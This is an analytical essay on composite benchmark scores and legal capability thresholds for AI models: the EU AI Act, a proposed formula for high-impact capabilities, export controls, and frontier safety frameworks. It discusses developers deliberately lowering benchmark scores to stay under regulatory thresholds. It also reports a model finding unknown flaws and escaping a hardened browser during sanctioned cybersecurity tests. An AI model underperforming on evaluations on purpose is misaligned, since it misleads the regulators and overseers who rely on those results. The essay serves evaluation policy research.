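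The inferred ability depends as much on the tests as on the models. Psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests, while Burnham's analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. Benchmark names aren't a reliable guide to how diverse a set is. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with the abilities their questions require, and gave nine of the benchmarks a validity of 0%.

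Language models can have uneven abilities even if they have only one to three underlying capabilities, although the ADeLe Team also considers these two claims inconsistent. Factor analysis subtracts each test's average, so it doesn't show weaknesses that all models share. Individual models can also have different strengths and weaknesses even when the first factor is strong. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a model's score on one test typically differs from what the general factor predicts by 0.45 standard deviations, or 9 points if scores on that test have a standard deviation of 20 points.

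The ADeLe Team instead defines 18 capabilities in advance and uses its rated questions to estimate a model's level on each. Adding new models doesn't change this scale, whereas an ECI value depends on the other models and benchmarks in the data. For 15 models, the profiles predicted success on unfamiliar tasks fairly well. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method assigned a higher chance of success to the correctly answered question 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the ECI was designed to compare models, not to predict answers to single questions. But ADeLe's profile is more useful for judging whether a model will manage a particular job.

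### Uneven people and their IQ

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test. Psychologists have long debated whether a person's full-scale IQ, the total from the whole test, still means much when the sub-scores differ widely.

Catherine Fiorello, James Hale and colleagues argued against using an overall intelligence score in *Interpreting Intelligence Test Results for Children With Disabilities* (2007). They studied children with learning disabilities, attention disorders or brain injuries, whose scores are often uneven. In these groups, scores on the different parts of the test shared little variation, so they recommended interpreting the separate abilities instead.

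Mark Daniel replied in the same year that this pattern is weak evidence about whether the total is valid, because selecting people whose sub-scores diverge automatically lowers the correlations between those scores. In his simulations, the total measured general ability equally well for people with even and uneven sub-scores. Marley Watkins, Joseph Glutting and Pui-Wa Lei also found in 2007 that full-scale IQ predicted school achievement about as well for children with large gaps between their scores as for others. Freberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2008 from achievement tests that children took years after their IQ tests.

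The studies of school achievement are the more direct evidence on prediction, and their result has a simple statistical explanation. If two sub-scores follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances, their average is independent of the gap between them. The average then predicts an outcome that depends on their sum equally well whether the gap is large or small. This does not hold for an outcome that depends on the weaker ability. A child with scores of 130 and 70 has the same average as one with 100 and 100, but will do worse at a task limited by the weaker ability.

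School achievement is broad, so strengths in some parts can make up for weaknesses in others. Much of the work people want AI systems to do is narrower or has a bottleneck. The gaps between abilities are also larger in AI models. Hardly any child who can take an IQ test is completely unable to form lasting memories, but GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage. Researchers could repeat the school studies by dividing models into those with even abilities and those with uneven ones, then checking whether the ECI predicts results on a benchmark left out of the index equally well for both groups. They would need to include tasks with bottlenecks, because a broad benchmark would probably favour the single score, as school achievement did.

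## Legal thresholds on composite scores

If a law imposes duties on companies whose models reach a certain score, an error that would barely matter in a ranking can decide whether a company has to comply. The company also has a reason to influence its score. The European Union has seriously considered using benchmark scores this way, but in practice it still relies on a measure of computing power.

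### How the EU AI Act singles out models

The EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against attackers and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

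The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to fall into this class. The model can have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that open the Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* and its companion pages reproduce these parts of the law.

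The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It names no benchmark or score. The recital calls this amount of computation one of several relevant approximations of capability. It also says that the threshold should change as technology improves and that benchmarks should supplement it, as Holistic AI shows. Under Article 52, a developer can still argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

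When the Commission designates a model itself, it has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
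- the number of registered end users

The annex lists criteria but gives no weights and doesn't say how many a model must meet, so officials decide how to combine them. For models that power AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, so one criterion may outweigh the rest in one case and not in another. A fixed formula could hardly allow for this, but without one a developer can't work out the result in advance.

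### The Commission's slow review

The Commission can change the compute threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can block. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the classification.

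An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed the review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and the systemic-risk criteria as de-prioritised, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that, as of April, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

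The Commission's version of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still has the 10²⁵ threshold and contains no capability score. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts that the Commission appointed in June 2026 might eventually help develop one. Its remit includes model classification and evaluation methods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. But in November 2026 the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

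CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticises the Act's "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" as a departure from its technologically neutral approach. A composite of several benchmarks would address part of this criticism because it measures what a model can do rather than what went into training it, but the Act would still be applying a single cutoff to a single number.

### A formula for high-impact capabilities

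Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) make the most detailed proposal for such a score in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which released it that October in the same collection as Burden and colleagues' study of generality. The proposal is advice and not law, and the editors state that the collection expresses its authors' opinions and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

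Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks and work through an example with four of them:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- GPQA Diamond, hard science questions
- MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a set of mathematics questions
- HumanEval, short programming tasks

The other two test agents on software and machine learning projects.

They collected results for 33 models, standardised each benchmark and calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum along which the models differ most. They interpret it as general capability. Because the means and scales stay fixed afterwards, a developer only has to insert four results, written as proportions between 0 and 1:

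score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Scores can range from −5.25 to 4.90. The four benchmarks have almost equal weights after standardisation, from 23% to 26%. The weights differ more in raw points, where one point on GPQA makes up for 1.65 points on HumanEval.

Hobbhahn and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99, the score of their reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They stress that this choice is only an illustration and that a regulator would have to choose on legal, policy and risk grounds. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach the threshold. The table shows some of the results.

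| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.107 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.827 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.108 |
| **GPT-4o (reference)** | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 |
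| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 |

Rounding can change whether a model meets a threshold. If you put GPT-4o's results into the formula with the printed, rounded weights, you get 0.977, which is below the threshold of 0.99 even though GPT-4o is the reference model. A regulation would have to specify the number of decimal places.

A threshold on the score would cover different models than the compute threshold does. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates that training Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German Digital-Magazin. This is nearly four times the EU threshold, yet the 3.1 version of the model scores only 0.523. DeepSeek-V3 scores well above GPT-4o, but its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. This figure uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter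 for each word or word fragment of training text, and the developer reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion words or fragments.

This is a good argument for measuring capability directly, but it depends on the four benchmarks being the right ones. They leave out most of what Annex XIII mentions, such as autonomy, tools and the kinds of input a model accepts.

### Minimum scores before the sum

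Testing every model on every benchmark would be expensive, so Hobbhahn and colleagues add preliminary minimums, whose percentages they also call illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The rest are tested on GPQA, with a minimum of 40%, and MATH, with a minimum of 45%. Only the models that remain are tested on the other benchmarks and receive a composite score.

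The first step removes 19 of the models in the paper's table. If failing either test is enough for removal, the second step removes three more, leaving eleven for the full calculation, and nine of those pass. The wording doesn't make clear whether a model must fail both tests to be removed. The minimums don't change which models in the table pass, because every model they remove also has a lower composite score than GPT-4o.

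The minimums limit how far high scores on some benchmarks can make up for a low score on another. Under the sum alone, a model with full marks on the other three benchmarks and zero on GPQA would score 1.63 and count as having high-impact capabilities, but with the minimums it would not. Whether that is desirable depends on the threshold's purpose. The minimums treat weakness in science questions as a sign that a model is less advanced overall, but a model that programs very well and knows no chemistry may still be worth regulating.

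Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which every benchmark runs from 0 to 1 and the score is a weighted average. The weights could come from the principal component, which makes them nearly equal, or from the regulator's view of what matters. They think this version would lose little and be easier to explain.

The choice of weights can still decide a case. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%. Mistral Large is better only at mathematics, but it would overtake GPT-4o if the weight on MATH rose from 25% to above 28% and the other three benchmarks shared the rest equally. A regulator who considered mathematics slightly more important than programming would then give Mistral new legal duties.

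### Three science questions

Under the original formula, Mistral Large falls 0.051 short of GPT-4o's score. That gap is equivalent to 1.6 percentage points on GPQA, or about three of the test's 198 questions.

If we treat those questions as a random sample of all the questions the test could have included, a score of 42% on one run has a standard error of 3.5 points. The gap is less than half of that. HumanEval, with 164 tasks, adds further error. These two tests alone give the composite score a standard error of about 0.13, two and a half times the gap.

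If Mistral Large's true score is 0.942 and the threshold stays at 0.993, a new test of the same kind would put the model over the threshold about a third of the time. The chance of misclassifying a model falls to around one in twenty when the model is roughly 0.2 from the threshold, and three of the other 32 models are closer than that.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs for GPQA, MATH and HumanEval. This reduces the error from a model answering the same question differently each time, but not the error from having chosen these 198 questions and not others. Even if it reduced both, the standard error would be about 0.07, still larger than Mistral Large's gap.

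The Act is about a model's capabilities, so a developer could reasonably contest a classification that three different questions might have reversed. This objection would still apply if the law defined the score by these exact questions, just as a driving test counts only what happens on the day, although the sampling of questions would then no longer matter for the verdict and developers would know where they stand.

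A regulator can instead decide in advance which error is worse. If it is worse to miss a capable model, the regulator could exempt only models that score at least 0.2 below the line. In the example, this would add Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini to the nine. If it is worse to burden developers without good evidence that their models are above the line, it could regulate only models that score at least 0.2 above it, which would exempt Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o itself. More questions of suitable difficulty would make the scores more precise, so both margins could be smaller.

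### A strong model with one of the lowest scores

DeepSeek-R1 has the third-lowest score of the 33 models, below Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 constantly reached its limit on tokens, the units of text a model produces, before it submitted an answer. DeepSeek reported 84.0% on MMLU-Pro and 71.5% on GPQA when it released the model in January 2025. R1 would have scored 2.15, more than twice the threshold, with those results and GPT-4o's results on the other two tests.

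Under the tiered procedure, R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have exempted it at the first step, before any other test could raise doubts, so the problem might have gone unnoticed.

Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as a proof of concept with "many known failures" and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous. They estimated a few missing results, and some other entries look wrong. For example, Llama 2 7B has 73% on MATH level 5, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 57%. Such entries also affect other models' scores, because the weights in the formula come from the same table.

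To check the method, Hobbhahn and colleagues altered the data and compared the new ranking with the old one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. After adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, tau was 0.97. Removing one benchmark gave 0.91 to 0.93, and removing two gave 0.80 to 0.88. Removing 20 randomly chosen models gave 0.98 on average. They conclude that the approach is robust enough for all practical purposes.

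That conclusion is fair for a ranking but too generous for a legal threshold. The 33 models form 528 pairs, most of them so far apart that hardly any disturbance would swap them. If only GPT-4o and Mistral Large changed places, tau would still be 0.996, but Mistral Large's legal status would change. A better check would count how many models cross the threshold.

The first component also explains only 69% of the variation between the models, and the second explains another 18%. Models with the same score can therefore differ considerably in ways that do not affect whether they meet the threshold.

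### Reasons to score low

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but a threshold that triggers costly duties gives those near it a reason to want a slightly lower score. Economists have measured this reaction to other thresholds. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that unusually many firms in France stop at 49 employees, where many labour regulations begin at 50.

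Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer can lower a model's score on purpose. It can make the model worse, either in general or on the benchmark where a drop lowers the total most. Or it can test the unchanged model badly, for example with poor tools.

Their first defence is that lowering its scores would hurt a company's reputation, because customers read them too. This should deter a large drop, but a company just above the threshold needs only a small one. With one fewer correct answer on GPQA, GPT-4o would have scored 0.976 and fallen below the threshold, and no customer would care about that difference.

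They also want to forbid developers from training on the test questions to raise or lower the result. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal violations. Hidden test questions would also help, because a developer can't prepare a model to fail questions that the developer hasn't seen. But hidden questions conflict with their aim of letting developers assess their own models with public benchmarks. A regulator could use the public set for the first assessment and a hidden set for spot checks.

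To prevent bad testing, Hobbhahn and colleagues specify how to run the question-and-answer benchmarks. The model gets no worked examples, writes out its reasoning and answers at a fixed level of randomness. For agent tests, the developer has to provide at least a command line, Python and an editing tool. The instructions don't specify a token limit, the setting that ruined R1's results. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could supply ready-made test software, and that would be the easiest place to set the limit.

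If the regulator gets substantially better results than the developer using the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's results should count. This rule is probably the most useful safeguard, provided the regulator has the staff and access to repeat the tests.

The preliminary minimums make manipulation easier. Under the sum, o3-mini's other results are strong enough to keep it above GPT-4o's line even with zero on MMLU-Pro. Under the tiered procedure, a drop from 79% to 64% on that test would be enough, and the regulator would not look at the other results. The regulator could close this gap by occasionally running the full set of tests on models reported to have failed the first step.

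### When the reference model moves

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a threshold has to rise as those models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months, and dropping a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum.

They chose GPT-4o as the reference for data from February 2025, but by July they already considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Using o1-preview, an early version of o1, instead raises the threshold from 0.99 to 2.79. Only two of the nine models would then qualify, and the extra duties would no longer apply to the other seven, even though those models had not changed.

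That result follows from the Act's definition, but it fits badly with managing risk. A model that could help someone cause serious harm in January can still do so in July, whatever its competitors have released since. A relative threshold makes more sense if the danger comes mainly from capabilities that nobody has had time to study, or if society has adapted to the older ones.

Developers also need to know which rules will apply to them. Training and preparing a large model can take longer than six months, so a company might plan a model under one threshold and release it under the next, with different benchmarks and weights. Compute is much easier to plan for because engineers can estimate it before training starts. Bertuzzi describes the EU's threshold as an early test of how well adaptive regulation can be combined with legal predictability.

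The procedure for delegated acts would make half-yearly updates difficult. Under Article 97 of the Act, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An update could take effect just as the next one was due. The Commission could avoid some of this delay by fixing the method in law and publishing only the current numbers, but it would have to show that the Act allows this. It could also judge each model by the threshold in force on its release date, so that later changes wouldn't alter the model's status.

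### Export controls on computers and chips

The United States has much longer experience with a composite score in regulation. From the early 1990s, American officials used composite theoretical performance (CTP) to decide which computers needed an export licence. They measured it in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). For each processor, they multiplied its theoretical speed by a factor for word length, the number of bits that it handles at once:

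L = 1/3 + word length / 96

The word-length factor was 1 for a 64-bit processor and 2/3 for a 32-bit one. If the processors shared memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others counted at 75%. Four 64-bit processors of 1,000 Mtops each, sharing memory, therefore had a CTP of 1,000 + 3 × 750, or 3,250 Mtops.

The limits couldn't keep up with ordinary computers. For China, Russia and other countries in the same group, the level above which exporters had to involve the government rose from 2,000 Mtops in 1998 to 190,000 in early 2002. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer had explained in 1998 that such a limit can work only if it is high enough that foreign buyers can't easily get machines at that level anyway, and low enough to cover the computers that important military applications need. Once everyday machines are powerful enough for those applications, no limit can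 meet both conditions.

The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Export Controls* (2000) that the export control system was ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. It also considered Mtops an outdated measure of what a computer can do.

In 2006, the US government replaced composite theoretical performance (CTP) with adjusted peak performance. The new measure counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies each processor's peak speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, a type common in specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 if it isn't. The new formula compared machines more accurately, but exporters still faced a threshold that new computers would soon exceed through ordinary progress.

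The later controls on AI chips show how manufacturers design products around a formula. In October 2022, the United States restricted chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Processing performance was defined as trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit with 4,992 and exactly met the second. In China, Nvidia then sold the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection of only 400 gigabytes per second.

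The rule covered a chip only if it met both conditions, so the manufacturer could avoid the rule by missing whichever condition was cheaper to miss. Hobbhahn and colleagues' preliminary minimums give AI developers the same choice.

A year later, the government dropped the condition on connections and set new limits on processing performance and on performance per unit of chip area. One of these limits was 2,400. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 but had faster memory than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. The formula left out memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model generates text. In April 2025, the government began to require a licence for the H20 too. It has since changed its policy on chip sales to China again.

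An AI developer may find it even easier than a chipmaker to adjust to a legal threshold, because retraining or retesting a model takes less time than designing a chip. But a developer that weakens its model may lose customers at once, since they can see the lower score on a leaderboard, where a chip's reduced connection speed wouldn't appear.

### Compute and revenue in American state laws

American states that regulate the most advanced models have not used capability scores. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning toward that total. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

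The combined threshold is met only when every condition is met, but the conditions concern the size of the project and the company rather than the model's capabilities. A developer can't avoid the threshold by making its model do badly on tests, and a small company knows it is exempt from the heaviest duties however well its model performs.

A legal threshold based on training computation can miss an efficient model. DeepSeek-V3 took about one thirtieth of the computation needed to reach California's threshold. But from 2027, the state's technology department will recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

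### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Private contracts can also depend on a judgment about an AI system's capability. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its rights covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the declaration.

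The companies apparently tried to make the term measurable. In December 2024, The Information reported that they had agreed to define AGI as reached once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it depends on prices, competition and costs as much as on what the systems can do.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified one. The companies published no test or threshold for the panel to use.

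OpenAI and Microsoft removed this link in April 2026. Under the terms they announced, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a total limit, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. When OpenAI's president said "we're there" about GPT-6 Astra that September, the claim no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

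## Whether one score can flag dangerous capabilities

The AGI clause was about how general a system is, while a safety rule is about how much harm it could do. These purposes need almost opposite formulas, and an average suits neither. A system's weakest area limits its generality, so a test of generality needs a rule close to the minimum (a power mean with a low exponent). Danger can come from a single strong area, so a test for danger needs a rule close to the maximum, such as an any-of rule (or a power mean with a high exponent).

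Suppose the first of our four areas is hacking, and a regulator sets a threshold of 65 on the average. Even and Uneven both average 60, so the rule flags neither, although Uneven scores 100 in hacking and in one other area. Lowering the threshold to 60 would flag both, although Even isn't outstanding at anything. No threshold on the average can separate them, because their averages are equal. A rule that flags any model scoring at least 90 in one or more areas would flag only Uneven.

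The average is also a poor measure of changes in dangerous capabilities. If Uneven's worst score rose from 0 to 30, its average would reach 67.5 and cross the threshold, even though its hacking score had not changed. In an average of ten areas, raising the hacking score from 50 to 100 adds only five points.

The maximum is too simple as well, because serious harm usually takes several abilities. A model that finds security flaws but can't plan still needs someone to direct the attack. A better rule takes the lowest score among the abilities that each threat requires, then the highest of those results:

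danger = maximum over threats (minimum over the abilities each threat requires)

If a cyberattack requires Uneven's first two areas and a biological attack requires the other two, Uneven scores 100 for the cyberattack and 0 for the biological attack, so its danger score is 100. If the cyberattack requires the first and third areas and the biological attack the second and fourth, its danger score is only 40. Even gets 60 in both cases. But a person can supply an ability the model lacks, so the list of required abilities depends on who might use the model.

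### Separate thresholds for each danger

The leading developers' safety frameworks set separate thresholds for each area of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, each with a High and a Critical threshold. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The table paraphrases the thresholds and gives GPT-6 Astra's levels from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

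| Area | High | Critical | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | helps a novice create a known threat | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | High |
| Cybersecurity | automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | Critical |
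| AI self-improvement | equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career assistant | fully automates AI research | below High |

If we count the levels as 0, 1 and 2, Astra's average is 1, which is High. High requires safeguards against misuse before release, while Critical requires safeguards even during development. The Critical requirement applied to Astra, and averaging would have removed it.

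OpenAI relied on more than a benchmark score when it rated Astra's cybersecurity capability. It had rated earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at High, but in August 2026 it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on that set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

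The threshold describes something a model can do, and the testers saw Astra do it, which is better evidence than a percentage. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to generalise from a few.

Astra's results in biology were mixed. It exceeded OpenAI's provisional thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory skill, and as a precaution, OpenAI treats it as having reached the High level. On the fourth test, which involves correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored at most 45%, compared with 54% for an expert at the 80th percentile. It did not reach the threshold on any of the four current tests for the Critical level.

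Anthropic also assesses dangerous capabilities by area. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached its chemical and biological threshold for known weapons (CB-1) but not the one for new weapons (CB-2). It found that Opus 5 had not crossed its separate threshold for automated AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) defines critical capability levels for severe threats, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

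An any-of rule only covers the dangers on its list. OpenAI's framework sets no High or Critical thresholds for nuclear and radiological threats, which it treats as a subject for research. Its three areas also leave out large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

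### How well general ability predicts a specific danger

A general score may still help evaluators decide which models to test more closely. Abilities tend to rise together, and most developers already publish general benchmark results, whereas a serious test of biological risk needs specialists and sometimes a laboratory. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that general capability accounts for much of the variation in scores on many safety benchmarks. They also found that more capable models tended to contain more knowledge useful for making weapons.

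If an evaluator tests only the models with the highest general scores, the share of dangerous models missed depends on the cutoff score and on how strongly general ability correlates with the dangerous ability. The table shows this share, assuming that the two abilities follow a joint normal distribution across models and that the top tenth of models in the dangerous ability are a real concern.

| Correlation | Testing the top fifth | Testing the top half |
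|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% missed | 0.1% missed |
| 0.8 | 21% missed | 2% missed |
| 0.5 | 49% missed | 16% missed |

A general score that has a correlation of 0.8 with a dangerous capability is a good filter when the threshold is low, but becomes a poor one as the threshold rises. The correlation is also likely to be weaker among only the leading models. General scores are therefore better for ruling out weak models than for identifying which strong models are dangerous.

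Top models with similar overall scores can differ substantially in dangerous capabilities. On version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 by only two points. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, these two are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the reported cybersecurity tests.

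A single score can miss dangerous capabilities partly because developers can choose which abilities to train. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 matches the larger Fable 5 on many practical tasks but is weaker at hacking and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. A developer could do the opposite and train a modest model mainly to hack. That model's overall score would be a poor guide to its hacking ability, even if the two are correlated across ordinary models.

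GPT-6 Astra also improved unevenly. It moved from High to Critical in cybersecurity, but it was at most slightly better than its predecessor on three tests that OpenAI uses as proxies for designing new biological threats. Where OpenAI tested two versions of Astra, the table gives the higher score.

| Prediction task | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells assemble properly | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
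| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

These are only two models from one company, and OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary. But anyone who had inferred Astra's biological risk from its progress in hacking would have expected it to be higher. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly warns against using its measurement of how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

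### What common benchmarks leave out

General scores can also miss a danger because their tests include few questions about it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. They wanted to know how many concern the model characteristics that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice links to systemic risk. The draft lists 13 capabilities, such as autonomy, and nine propensities, or tendencies, such as making up facts.

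Prandi and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the questions into these categories. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had also sorted, the model agreed well with the experts (Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). The researchers then decided which categories bear on each of the Code's four main risks, since the Code doesn't specify this.

| Risk | Share of questions | Questions most directly about it |
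|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyberattacks | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight or self-replication |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because nearly all of it comes from questions about hallucination and bias. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary factual questions from MMLU, on which any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Only 0.3% of the whole collection tests whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The figure for loss of control is also inflated, because 813 of its 844 questions concern misalignment with human intent, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories.

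In a composite that gave every question equal weight, a model that went from failing all 31 cyberattack questions to passing them all would gain 0.016 percentage points, which would be lost in rounding.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. The collection includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, but about 100,000 of them appear to be training questions that come with the benchmark and don't affect a model's score. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, which they considered less relevant to safety, although programming skill matters for cyberattacks. The zeros are more reliable, because a few sorting errors would hardly change them.

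Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers commonly report, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential tests, so the study doesn't show that nobody tests for these dangers. It also leaves open whether general benchmarks can predict danger, since a test can predict an ability it doesn't directly measure. But if the only evidence is indirect, somebody has to check the prediction against direct tests, and the six benchmarks can't provide that check.

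### Adding a second trigger

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes combining a general score with tests for specific harms. Vanschoren wrote the study for the same Joint Research Centre collection and also worked on the formula for high-impact capabilities.

The argument is that high capability and high risk are different things. A model below the frontier may still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and a general score may not reveal it. Vanschoren therefore wants two triggers for the EU's extra duties: high general capability, and harmful tendencies that show up in safety benchmarks. The study describes the decision as based on "a combination" of the two, without specifying how they combine. Its argument requires an "or":

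flag the model if general score ≥ g, or if any harm score ≥ its own threshold

With an "and", a model below the frontier could never qualify, however harmful it was.

Vanschoren suggests testing in two stages to save money. Every model first takes a set of general benchmarks and some inexpensive tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score below a threshold on the general benchmarks and show no warning signs are usually exempt from further testing, unless their developers intend them for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. The others then take targeted tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

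This weakens the second trigger. With a general threshold of 65, Uneven would leave the process after the first stage, and nobody would test its hacking ability unless it had raised a red flag on manipulation or loss of control. An evaluator could fix this by setting the first threshold much lower, or by giving every model a short test of hacking and biology. The short test seems better, because it would also catch a specialised model with a very low general score.

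Vanschoren calls safety benchmarks immature and notes that existing ones cover only some of the relevant harms. The survey SafetyPrompts lists 144 sets of safety tests, but many are very narrow, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. AI Luminate, a broader set from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 hazards, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. Vanschoren wants experts to probe models by hand as well, because a fixed set of questions can miss harms that nobody foresaw.

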